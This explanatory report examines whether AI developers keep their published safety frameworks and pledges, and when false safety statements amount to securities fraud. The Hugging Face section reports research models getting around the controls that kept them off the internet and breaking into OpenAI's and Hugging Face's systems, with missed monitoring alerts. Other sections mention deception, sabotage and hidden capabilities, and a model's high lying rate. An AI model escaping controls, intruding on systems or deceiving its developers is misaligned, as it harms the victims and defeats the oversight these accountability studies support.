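# Holding AI companies to their published safety commitments

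## What have AI companies promised about safety, and which promises can be checked?

Large AI developers publish documents about the dangers of their models, including what they test for, what the tests showed, and what they will do if a model turns out to be too dangerous to release. Many have also signed safety pledges at the request of governments. Until recently, no law required any of this. Critics have accused some companies of not doing what they wrote. A say-do gap is a difference between what a company publicly says it does and what it does. Any attempt to close one has to start from the wording, because evidence can contradict only some of the statements in these documents.

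### The documents

A safety framework is a company's standing policy on which AI risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set level of risk. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023, and eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, while OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework.

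A system card is published with a particular model and reports its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to also publishing a newer kind of document, a risk report, every three to six months, whether or not it has released anything. Each risk report covers all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models and explains whether the company thinks their benefits justify their risks. Anthropic may redact parts of the public version but promises to disclose that each redaction exists.

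### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments set out in the Biden White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Eight more companies signed that year, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to White House announcements. Some commitments were fairly definite, such as publishing a report with safety evaluations and the model's important limitations for every significant new public release within scope. Others were less definite, such as to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" and to support AI that helps meet society's greatest challenges.

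Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it applied only to those more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The drafters did not specify whether "current" meant July 2023 or the date of each release. If it meant the date of release, a company would not have to report on a new model that was less powerful than the leading one.

Sixteen companies went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where they agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI policy documents) committed each company to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable and to explain how it would stay below them. If no safeguard could keep a model's risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. A note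 at the end adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." The companies also promised to be transparent with the public about all this, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Each company decides for itself whether that exception applies.

### What a typical framework contains

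The central rule in most frameworks is that if a model can do X, the company must have safeguard Y in place. X is called a capability threshold. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, and Critical if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for a High model and during development for a Critical one. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

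There are two main kinds of safeguards. Security measures protect the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it, from theft. Deployment safeguards, such as filtering users' requests and monitoring their activity, make the released model harder to misuse. The commitments also include conditions for halting if a model develops the capability before the safeguards are ready.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the twelve published frameworks. All twelve included deployment safeguards, and eleven included security for the model weights. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only seven dealt with elicitation, the effort to draw out everything a model can do during a test. Without it, a dangerous model can appear harmless.

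Anthropic and OpenAI, which have two of the most detailed frameworks, have both worked on revisions since that count. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. It now commits to delaying a highly capable model when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It argues that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

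### Four kinds of statement

Every sentence in these documents states a present fact, a promise, an opinion or an aspiration. These four kinds differ in what it would take to prove the company wrong.

A statement of present fact describes what a company does now. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) consists largely of such statements. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that OpenAI said it trains its models without a connection to the internet and can stop the output of a research job within 35 seconds of an order. A network log showing an outside connection would disprove the first claim, and a timed drill that took two minutes would disprove the second. Likewise, one untested release would disprove "We test every model before release." Checking such claims is difficult because the logs belong to the company.

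A promise can be insincere when a company makes it, but the company can only break it later. A number or a date makes the breach easy to recognise. Anthropic's current policy, for example, promises a risk report every three to six months, unredacted copies for at least 200 employees, and an outside review of procedural compliance about once a year. Anyone can notice a missing report, but only insiders would notice if a report had gone to 150 employees instead of 200.

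Anthropic had a very small breach of this kind. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month interval ran out. The disclosure is still in the policy's online version history (Anthropic, 2026). The company said the extra days had produced better tests, judged that the lapse posed minimal risk, and lengthened the interval to six months. Two dates are enough to prove the breach, but outsiders learned of it because Anthropic told them.

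A company's opinions are harder to check. In February 2026 Anthropic gave its "determination" that the model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like." If the model later turned out to have crossed the threshold, that alone would not show that Anthropic had misled anyone, because careful people misjudge things. Discrediting the statement would require evidence that the people behind it did not believe it, that a fact they gave in support was untrue, or that they left out test results pointing the other way. Such evidence would be in internal messages and drafts, which outsiders seldom see unless a court or a regulator can demand them.

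Aspirations are almost impossible to falsify. Anthropic publishes safety goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which its policy describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", so it can miss one without contradicting anything it has said. But when a company reports that it has met a goal, it makes a factual claim that can be true or false. For example, in an update to the roadmap, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had completed a goal by writing an internal report on data retention, which went to its leadership on 29 March 2026.

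Many of the most important commitments combine a promise with an opinion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that the company does not deploy models at the High threshold "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". This is worded as a present fact but works as a promise, and its condition is an opinion because OpenAI decides what is sufficient. To prove a breach, an outsider would have to show that OpenAI released a High model without concluding that the risks were sufficiently minimized, or without honestly believing it, and showing that the risk was large would not be enough.

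### How much the frameworks commit to

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI tried to measure how firm these texts are. They scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion has a checklist and a score from 0% (no mention) through 50% (decent information with important gaps) to 100% (exemplary). Frameworks score lower for writing "we may consider" than for writing "we will". One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the four dimensions, another did it for governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. The team gave its reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can dispute any of them.

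Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 of the United Arab Emirates (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and NVIDIA (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). The median was 18%.

| Dimension | What it covers | Median | Best provisions of all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown risks, modelling how harm would happen | 16% | 47% |
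| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting tolerable risk, thresholds and matching safeguards | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | Security, deployment safeguards, monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks, who audits | 20% | 75% |

Low scores against these criteria prove little by themselves, because the criteria describe what industries with decades of practice do, and three of the assessors had helped write the proposal they are based on. A more informative figure is 51%, the overall score a company would get by copying the best existing provision on every criterion. That is almost three times the median.

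Stelling and colleagues graded only text, so a company with good safety practices but little documentation scores poorly. Scorecards that also count other evidence rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, for example, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The team disclosed that SaferAI helped G42 write the framework that came third. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the text that the team had scored.

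Some of the scores on individual criteria are more useful than the totals for catching broken promises. No company scored above 10% for setting a measurable standard that its safeguards against misuse must meet, such as a maximum rate at which users get round them. None scored above 50% for committing to halt development when safeguards fall short. xAI says it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", so it must first judge the risks to be both, and even then it would not be obliged to act. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so the commitment might no longer bind Meta if a rival released an equally capable model. All twelve companies scored zero on whether they promise to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

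The assessors suggest that such frameworks work better as tools for a company's own learning than as a basis for outsiders to hold it to account, and they accept that flexible wording may be reasonable while the science is young. That is a fair defence of vague thresholds, but a weaker one of the gaps in governance, because banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers and internal auditors. Governance is also where the median provisions fall furthest short of the best available.

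### What enforcement needs

Holding a company to any of these statements requires definite wording, a way to discover a breach, someone entitled to act on it, and a consequence. All four are necessary, so a precise promise is no more enforceable than a vague one if nobody can check whether the company has kept it.

The companies have lately added most to the ways a broken commitment could be discovered. Anthropic's policy provides for anonymous reports from staff, protection from retaliation and the yearly outside review, although that review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An outside reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic wrote a risk report on time without assessing whether its conclusion was sound. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire,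 would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

Finding a breach achieves little if only the company may respond to it. The 2023 pledges called for some outside oversight, but the Associated Press noted that day that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable (*White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, PBS, 2023). Under Anthropic's policy, an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, and the board hears about reports of non-compliance every quarter. At OpenAI, a board committee can review the leadership's decisions, and the full board can reverse them. All of these people work for the company or sit on its board. An investor, a customer or a state attorney general needs a separate legal right to step in.

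A company that breaks a purely voluntary promise risks embarrassing itself and losing staff who took the promise seriously, and perhaps some customers. California can now also fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks, though Stelling and colleagues observe that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

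## How often have AI companies departed from what they published?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the sixteen companies that signed the 2023 White House pledges had kept them. They found public evidence for about half of what the companies had promised. The lack of public evidence for the other half doesn't show that the companies broke those promises.

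### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on the wording of the pledges. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for the weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits which staff can access the weights. A company got a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Leaks, news reports and outside analysis did not count.

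Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team discussed the disagreements. The team calls this level of agreement substantial, though two people guessing at random would agree on about half of such questions. It attributes much of the disagreement to vague wording in the pledges.

| Signed | Scores |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% |
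| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Adobe 37%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% |

The companies' average score was 53%. They scored worst on securing model weights, where eleven got zero. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% for this commitment, but its results section gives 22.9%. The lower figure must be right, because with eleven zeros and no full marks, the companies could have earned at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 21%.

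A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a commitment. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven without publishing evidence of it and still score badly. A company that described its weight security in detail, for example, would help thieves.

The scores can also overstate how well companies kept their commitments. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking and related ways of marking AI-made content, but half of them make no audio or image models and mostly passed by default. Companies also got credit for any constructive step, including where their other conduct contradicted it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection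 of child sexual exploitation.

Public reporting is the one commitment that a company could breach by failing to publish a document. Even OpenAI, the top scorer, lost points there because the researchers did not find adequate reports of its flagship model's limitations or suitable uses. But OpenAI could argue that the ambiguous phrase "the current industry frontier" excluded that model. The White House gave the eight companies that signed in September a clearer rule, which covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

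### Seoul and the AI Safety Index

The simplest test of whether a company kept the Seoul commitments of 2024 is whether it published a safety framework. In 2025, METR counted twelve companies with frameworks, including ten of the sixteen original signatories. The other six signatories are IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi and Zhipu, though some may have published documents that METR did not count.

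xAI published a framework, but late. Its February 2025 draft consisted largely of placeholders, and the fuller version came out in August, six months after the deadline, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and alleges violations of them, so the article is partly an accuser's account.

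The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the newest broad scorecard. A panel of experts graded nine companies for it in July. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 out of 4.3), ahead of OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01), according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The panel gave its lowest grades for existential safety plans, where no company got better than a D+ and six got an F.

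These grades cover safety practice in general, so a company that promised very little can get an F without breaking a promise. Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the reviewers also found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. A company that openly withdraws a promise may deserve a lower grade, but it can no longer break it. Finding out whether companies did what they said requires looking at particular promises.

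### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

In February 2026 OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards at that level against misalignment, in which a model deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, and so had violated a California law, in force since January, that requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

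OpenAI denied this, calling the framework's wording "ambiguous" (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It said the safeguards were needed only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI's tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found that the model lacked this autonomy.

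The first dispute is about what the framework meant. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text did not look ambiguous. Gallagher reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same view. OpenAI's case would be stronger if it had clarified the framework before the release instead of explaining its reading in the system card for the model at issue. According to Gallagher, OpenAI announced in the card's introduction that it was "activating associated safeguards", but conceded on page 29 that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

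OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure the model's long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. So even under OpenAI's reading of the rule, its tests could not settle whether it had complied. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation.

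### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

An earlier OpenAI promise looked much more definite because it contained a number. In July 2023 the company announced that over four years it would devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to superalignment, its term for the problem of controlling AI systems far more intelligent than people. Compute is the processing power needed to train and study models. OpenAI set up a team for the work under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike.

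Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Days later, Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune*, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had agreed in response to Leike's criticism that the company had a lot more to do on safety and said it was committed to doing it, but he did not address the percentage.

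OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its compute was ambiguous. According to Kahn's sources, the team never learned whether it meant a fifth every year, 5% a year for four years, or a small amount at first and most of it at the end. On the last reading, OpenAI has until July 2027 to keep the pledge. It might also count safety research by other teams towards the total. But these possibilities are hard to reconcile with OpenAI turning down requests from the team it had set up to do the work, so a breach seems more likely. The evidence is testimony from unnamed people, though, and settling the matter would require OpenAI's own records of who used its chips.

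### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, several models got around the controls that kept them off the internet while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company had never released. OpenAI acknowledged that the models had been "operating under reduced safeguards".

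The incident raised doubts about OpenAI's monitoring in particular. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its tests. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings, including an alert from a monitoring tool on 27 June. So OpenAI could truthfully have said at the time that it monitored its models, though the monitoring did not prevent the attack.

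However, OpenAI had promised more than a monitor. Its framework provides for safeguards against misalignment when it deploys a model on a large scale inside the company. The same safeguards were at issue in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, and in July some experts told Fortune (2026) that they doubted OpenAI had implemented them properly. Whether OpenAI broke the framework depends partly on whether a cybersecurity test, or any other use staff were making of the research model, counts as large-scale internal deployment. A model able to attack another company from inside a test arguably needed the safeguards either way, which is a good reason to rewrite the rule but does not prove that OpenAI broke the existing one.

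In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI promised stricter controls on its infrastructure, even though they would slow research, and conceded that its monitoring during internal testing needed strengthening. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and two independent research firms published their own (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation, and California has sued. OpenAI made more exact claims about containment in November, after the incident, so those claims should be judged on what has happened since.

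### Anthropic's estimate of its own acceleration

The case against Anthropic concerns the accuracy of a risk report. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, and its risk reports discuss how close the company is to it. In the public version of its August 2026 report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) summarised this as less than twice as fast as the work would go without AI.

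METR, which had access to a private version of the report, found that Anthropic was less sure in that version. Anthropic's central estimate was a factor of just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

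In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

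Anthropic's public sentence may well have been literally true, because its central estimate was below two. But the estimate was so close to two that the uncertainty mattered more than the estimate, and the sentence left that uncertainty out.

METR's better-known finding is that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This is weaker evidence against the August report because it describes October and compares Anthropic's progress with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025, whereas the August claim compared research with AI to research without it. METR said it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

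In reply, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who serves as its Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Outsiders can do little to settle the question. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative because it said the evidence could help other developers go faster. McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check.

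### What kind of departure each case was

These four cases, and some smaller ones, involve quite different failings. Gallagher reports that xAI's August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

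Google has promised new evaluations whenever an update materially improves a model's performance. In February 2026 it released a new version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the new version, and later said that Google had also done additional evaluations. A week after that release, Google published a model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on that newer model since its launch.

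| Case | Kind of departure | Main point in dispute | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute pledge | Probable breach | How to count the 20% | Former staff and unnamed sources |
| xAI's honesty threshold | Apparent breach | Whether it covered coding models | A published test score |
| xAI's Seoul framework | Late publication | Little | Publication dates |
| Google's Deep Think | Alleged late publication | Whether old evaluations still applied | Benchmark scores and a later model card |
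| Anthropic's August report | Inaccurate report, by omission | How misleading the omission was | METR's access to a private version |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Disputed wording | Whether the rule required autonomy | OpenAI's system card |
| Hugging Face attack | Control failure, disputed wording | Whether the internal safeguards applied | The victim's own detection |

In most of these cases, the company argues that the rule was narrower than its critics thought or did not cover the model in question, but does not deny the basic facts. The company wrote the rule in each case and was usually also the first to interpret it.

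### What can be said about frequency

The cases involve four leading developers, so the problem is not limited to one company. They can't be used to calculate how often companies depart from their commitments, because nobody knows how many checkable promises the companies have made, and people write about the ones that seem to have been broken.

Comparing companies by their number of known cases would be even worse, because the companies that disclose the most give their critics the most to work with. For instance, Anthropic's August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in its safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and it revised one of its past risk ratings for the worse as a result. No scorecard based on public documents could have caught this, so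 a company with the same gap and no risk reports would look better.

The known cases are therefore a minimum, and the best hint of how many more there are comes from checks by people with inside access. METR has reviewed the section on automated research in both of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports. In the February report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, and that its evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. In the August report, METR found the understatement about acceleration. Both sections had significant flaws, although METR agreed both times that the risk was low. Two reviews at one company that volunteered for them cannot establish a rate for the industry, but they suggest that public scorecards miss a good deal.

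## When is a false statement about safety securities fraud?

Unlike watchdog groups, investors who think a company misled them can force it to hand over internal documents and its executives to answer questions under oath, if their lawsuit gets far enough. The main American rule for such suits is Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, adopted in 1942. It prohibits untrue statements of material fact, and omissions that make other statements misleading, in connection with buying or selling a security.

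Since a 1995 reform, investors have generally received no documents from the company until a judge rules that their complaint can proceed. They have to write the complaint from what former employees, regulators and journalists have revealed. Much the same material exposed the departures from safety commitments at OpenAI and xAI.

### What an investor has to prove

An investor claiming securities fraud must allege a material misrepresentation or omission, scienter (an intent to deceive, or recklessness), a connection with the purchase or sale of a security, reliance, an economic loss, and a causal link between the falsehood and the loss. Judge Shalina Kumar listed these elements in *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation* (2025, on FindLaw), a ruling about GM's driverless-car subsidiary Cruise.

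Judges read a statement as a reasonable investor would have read it at the time. The complaint has to specify who made the statement, when, and why it was false. A true statement can also mislead if it is a half-truth, as when a developer announces that its model passed nine safety tests but omits that it failed a tenth.

A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. Materiality depends on the size of the business as well as the seriousness of the lie. A false claim about testing one AI model might matter little to someone buying shares in Google's parent company, which earns most of its money from advertising, but a great deal to someone buying shares in Anthropic, which sells little except access to its models.

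Scienter means knowing that a statement is false, or being reckless about whether it is. Recklessness requires much more than carelessness, and courts usually look for several obvious warning signs that the speaker ignored. The facts in the complaint must also make fraud at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. Lawsuits over safety statements may fail this test because confusion inside a fast-moving company is often a believable explanation.

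Few shareholders have ever read a system card, but they may still be able to establish that they relied on a false statement in one. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed investors in widely traded shares to presume reliance, on the theory that the market price reflects all public statements, including false ones. The company can defeat the presumption by showing that the statement did not affect the price.

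Suppose a false safety claim keeps a share at $100 when it would trade at $94 if the truth were known. Someone who buys at $100 and still holds the share when the truth comes out has lost $6 because of the falsehood. If the price falls another $10 that day for unrelated reasons, the investor cannot recover that $10. Someone who bought before the company made the claim and never sold cannot recover anything, because Rule 10b-5 protects only people who bought or sold after the claim.

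The SEC does not have to prove reliance or loss when it sues. Under a related statute, it can also act against some statements that were merely negligent.

### Praise, opinions, silence and predictions

Much of what AI companies write about safety falls into categories that are hard to sue over. One is puffery, meaning praise or aspiration too vague for a court to treat as a statement of fact. Even if a court doesn't dismiss a claim over a vague statement as puffery, the claim can still fail later. Goldman Sachs had told investors that its clients' interests always came first, and shareholders sued in 2010, alleging that it had bet against its own clients. In 2023 an appeals court refused to let them sue as a class because it found the link between such generic statements and the later fall in the share price too weak.

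The Supreme Court set the rule for statements of opinion in *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had told investors it believed its contracts were legal, and the government later sued it over alleged kickbacks. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion can still create liability if the speaker does not hold it, if it contains a false fact, or if it omits facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. For example, "We believe our conduct is lawful" could mislead if the company had never consulted a lawyer. But a company need not disclose every fact that weighs against its opinion, such as the doubts of one junior lawyer whose senior colleagues disagreed. *Omnicare* was not a Rule 10b-5 case, but many lower courts apply its reasoning to that rule.

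In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a pure omission cannot support a claim under the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misstatements, even if another regulation required the disclosure. Investors had complained that Macquarie Infrastructure did not warn them that a new limit on sulphur in shipping fuel threatened its fuel-storage business. An AI company that publishes nothing about a failed test is therefore less exposed under this rule than one that publishes only some of the results.

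In 1995 Congress created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements, which include predictions and management's plans, so a promise to test future models would probably qualify. A company is not liable in private suits over such a statement if it attached meaningful warnings, or if investors cannot prove that it actually knew the statement was false. The safe harbor does not cover claims about the present or statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public.

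### The stricter rule for registration statements

Before an IPO, a company must file a registration statement with the SEC, which includes the prospectus for buyers. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes the company liable for a material false statement in this filing even if everyone involved acted honestly. Directors and the banks selling the shares can avoid liability by showing they investigated with reasonable care, but the company cannot.

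| | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Any connected with buying or selling a security | Only the registration statement |
| Who can sue | Buyers, sellers and the SEC | Buyers who can trace their shares to the offering |
| State of mind | Knowledge or recklessness | Irrelevant for the company |
| Reliance | Necessary, though courts often presume it | Usually unnecessary |
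| Cause of the loss | Investors must prove it | The company must disprove it |
| Missing facts | Only if they make a statement misleading | Also if the law required the company to state them |

Investors still have to show that the statement was false or misleading and that it was material. They also have at most three years from the offering to sue, and tracing their shares to the offering becomes difficult once other shares enter the market.

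### Cruise: "fully driverless" and "Level 4"

In October 2023 a human driver's car knocked a pedestrian in San Francisco into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Investors sued GM, Cruise and six executives that December, in a case also called *Shamoon v. GM*. They alleged that the defendants had exaggerated what Cruise's technology could do for more than two years, and that Cruise had then concealed part of the accident. In March 2025 Judge Kumar decided which claims could go ahead. At that stage judges assume that the allegations are true, so the ruling did not settle whether anyone had lied.

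The defendants had repeatedly called the cars "fully driverless". The investors argued that this was false because remote workers had to help every 2.5 to 5 miles. GM answered that the phrase meant only that nobody sat in the car as a safety driver. Kumar agreed, because GM had consistently explained the phrase that way and Cruise had disclosed that it used remote operators.

The engineering standards body SAE gives "Level 4" a technical definition in its scale of driving automation. A Level 4 system must do all the driving within its permitted conditions and, if something goes wrong, bring the car to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The investors alleged that remote operators directed the cars 2–4% of the time and that cars often got stranded in traffic. The defendants replied that stopping in traffic could be what the standard called for. Kumar left that dispute for later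 and ruled that the allegations plausibly contradicted the definition, even though the existence of remote operators was consistent with "fully driverless".

The judge dismissed the claim based on Cruise's statement that its cars were "safer than a human driver", because the complaint described many examples of the cars driving erratically but gave no comparable figures for human drivers. An AI developer that called its model safer than its rivals' could use the same defence unless investors had test results for both.

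Most of the executives escaped the "Level 4" claims because the investors could not show scienter. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, chaired Cruise's board and received quarterly updates on the technology, but the investors could not show that the updates contained the facts that ruled out Level 4. By contrast, they alleged that Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, received monthly statistics on remote interventions and calls about broken-down cars "almost every night". Kumar let the claims proceed against Vogt, Cruise's chief operating officer and Cruise itself. An earlier Cruise chief executive had told investors that there was no "human in the loop". That statement was plausibly false, but the plaintiffs failed to show that he knew it was.

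This protects executives who repeat safety claims without looking closely at the evidence. Formal reporting, such as the quarterly updates on non-compliance that Anthropic's board receives, makes it harder for them to remain ignorant. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026), by lawyers at Cooley, points out that a new Connecticut law requires large developers to give their officers and directors quarterly summaries of internal reports about catastrophic risk. Investors could use those summaries to argue that the leadership knew a public statement was false.

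Claims about the accident also survived against Cruise and Vogt. Cruise had given the media a video that ended before the dragging, and Vogt had insisted on approving any video or statement. Kumar relied mainly on an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise had released, to assess the statements about the accident, and used the SAE standard to assess those about "Level 4". Pao and colleagues therefore give Cruise's regulatory record too large a role when they write that the court used it as the benchmark for the company's public statements. Regulators mattered more in bringing out the truth, because Cruise publicly admitted the dragging only when California suspended its permit. The investors linked that admission, and the recall of all Cruise's driverless cars two weeks later, to falls in GM's share price.

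GM initially remained in the case only because its lawyers had waited too long to challenge the claims over statements that Cruise could make money without further research. In February 2026 Kumar dismissed those claims against GM and its executives too, because former Cruise leaders had made the statements, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors' Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026). A parent company can thus avoid liability for what its AI subsidiary's executives tell investors, even when the subsidiary accounts for much of the parent's value.

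### SolarWinds: a promise on a website

SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. In December 2020 it disclosed that hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates, which thousands of customers had installed. The SEC sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. Part of the case concerned a "Security Statement" on the SolarWinds website, in which the company told customers that it enforced strong passwords and restricted access to its systems. The SEC alleged that SolarWinds gave many employees administrator rights they did not need, and that one password was "solarwinds123". SolarWinds denied misleading anyone.

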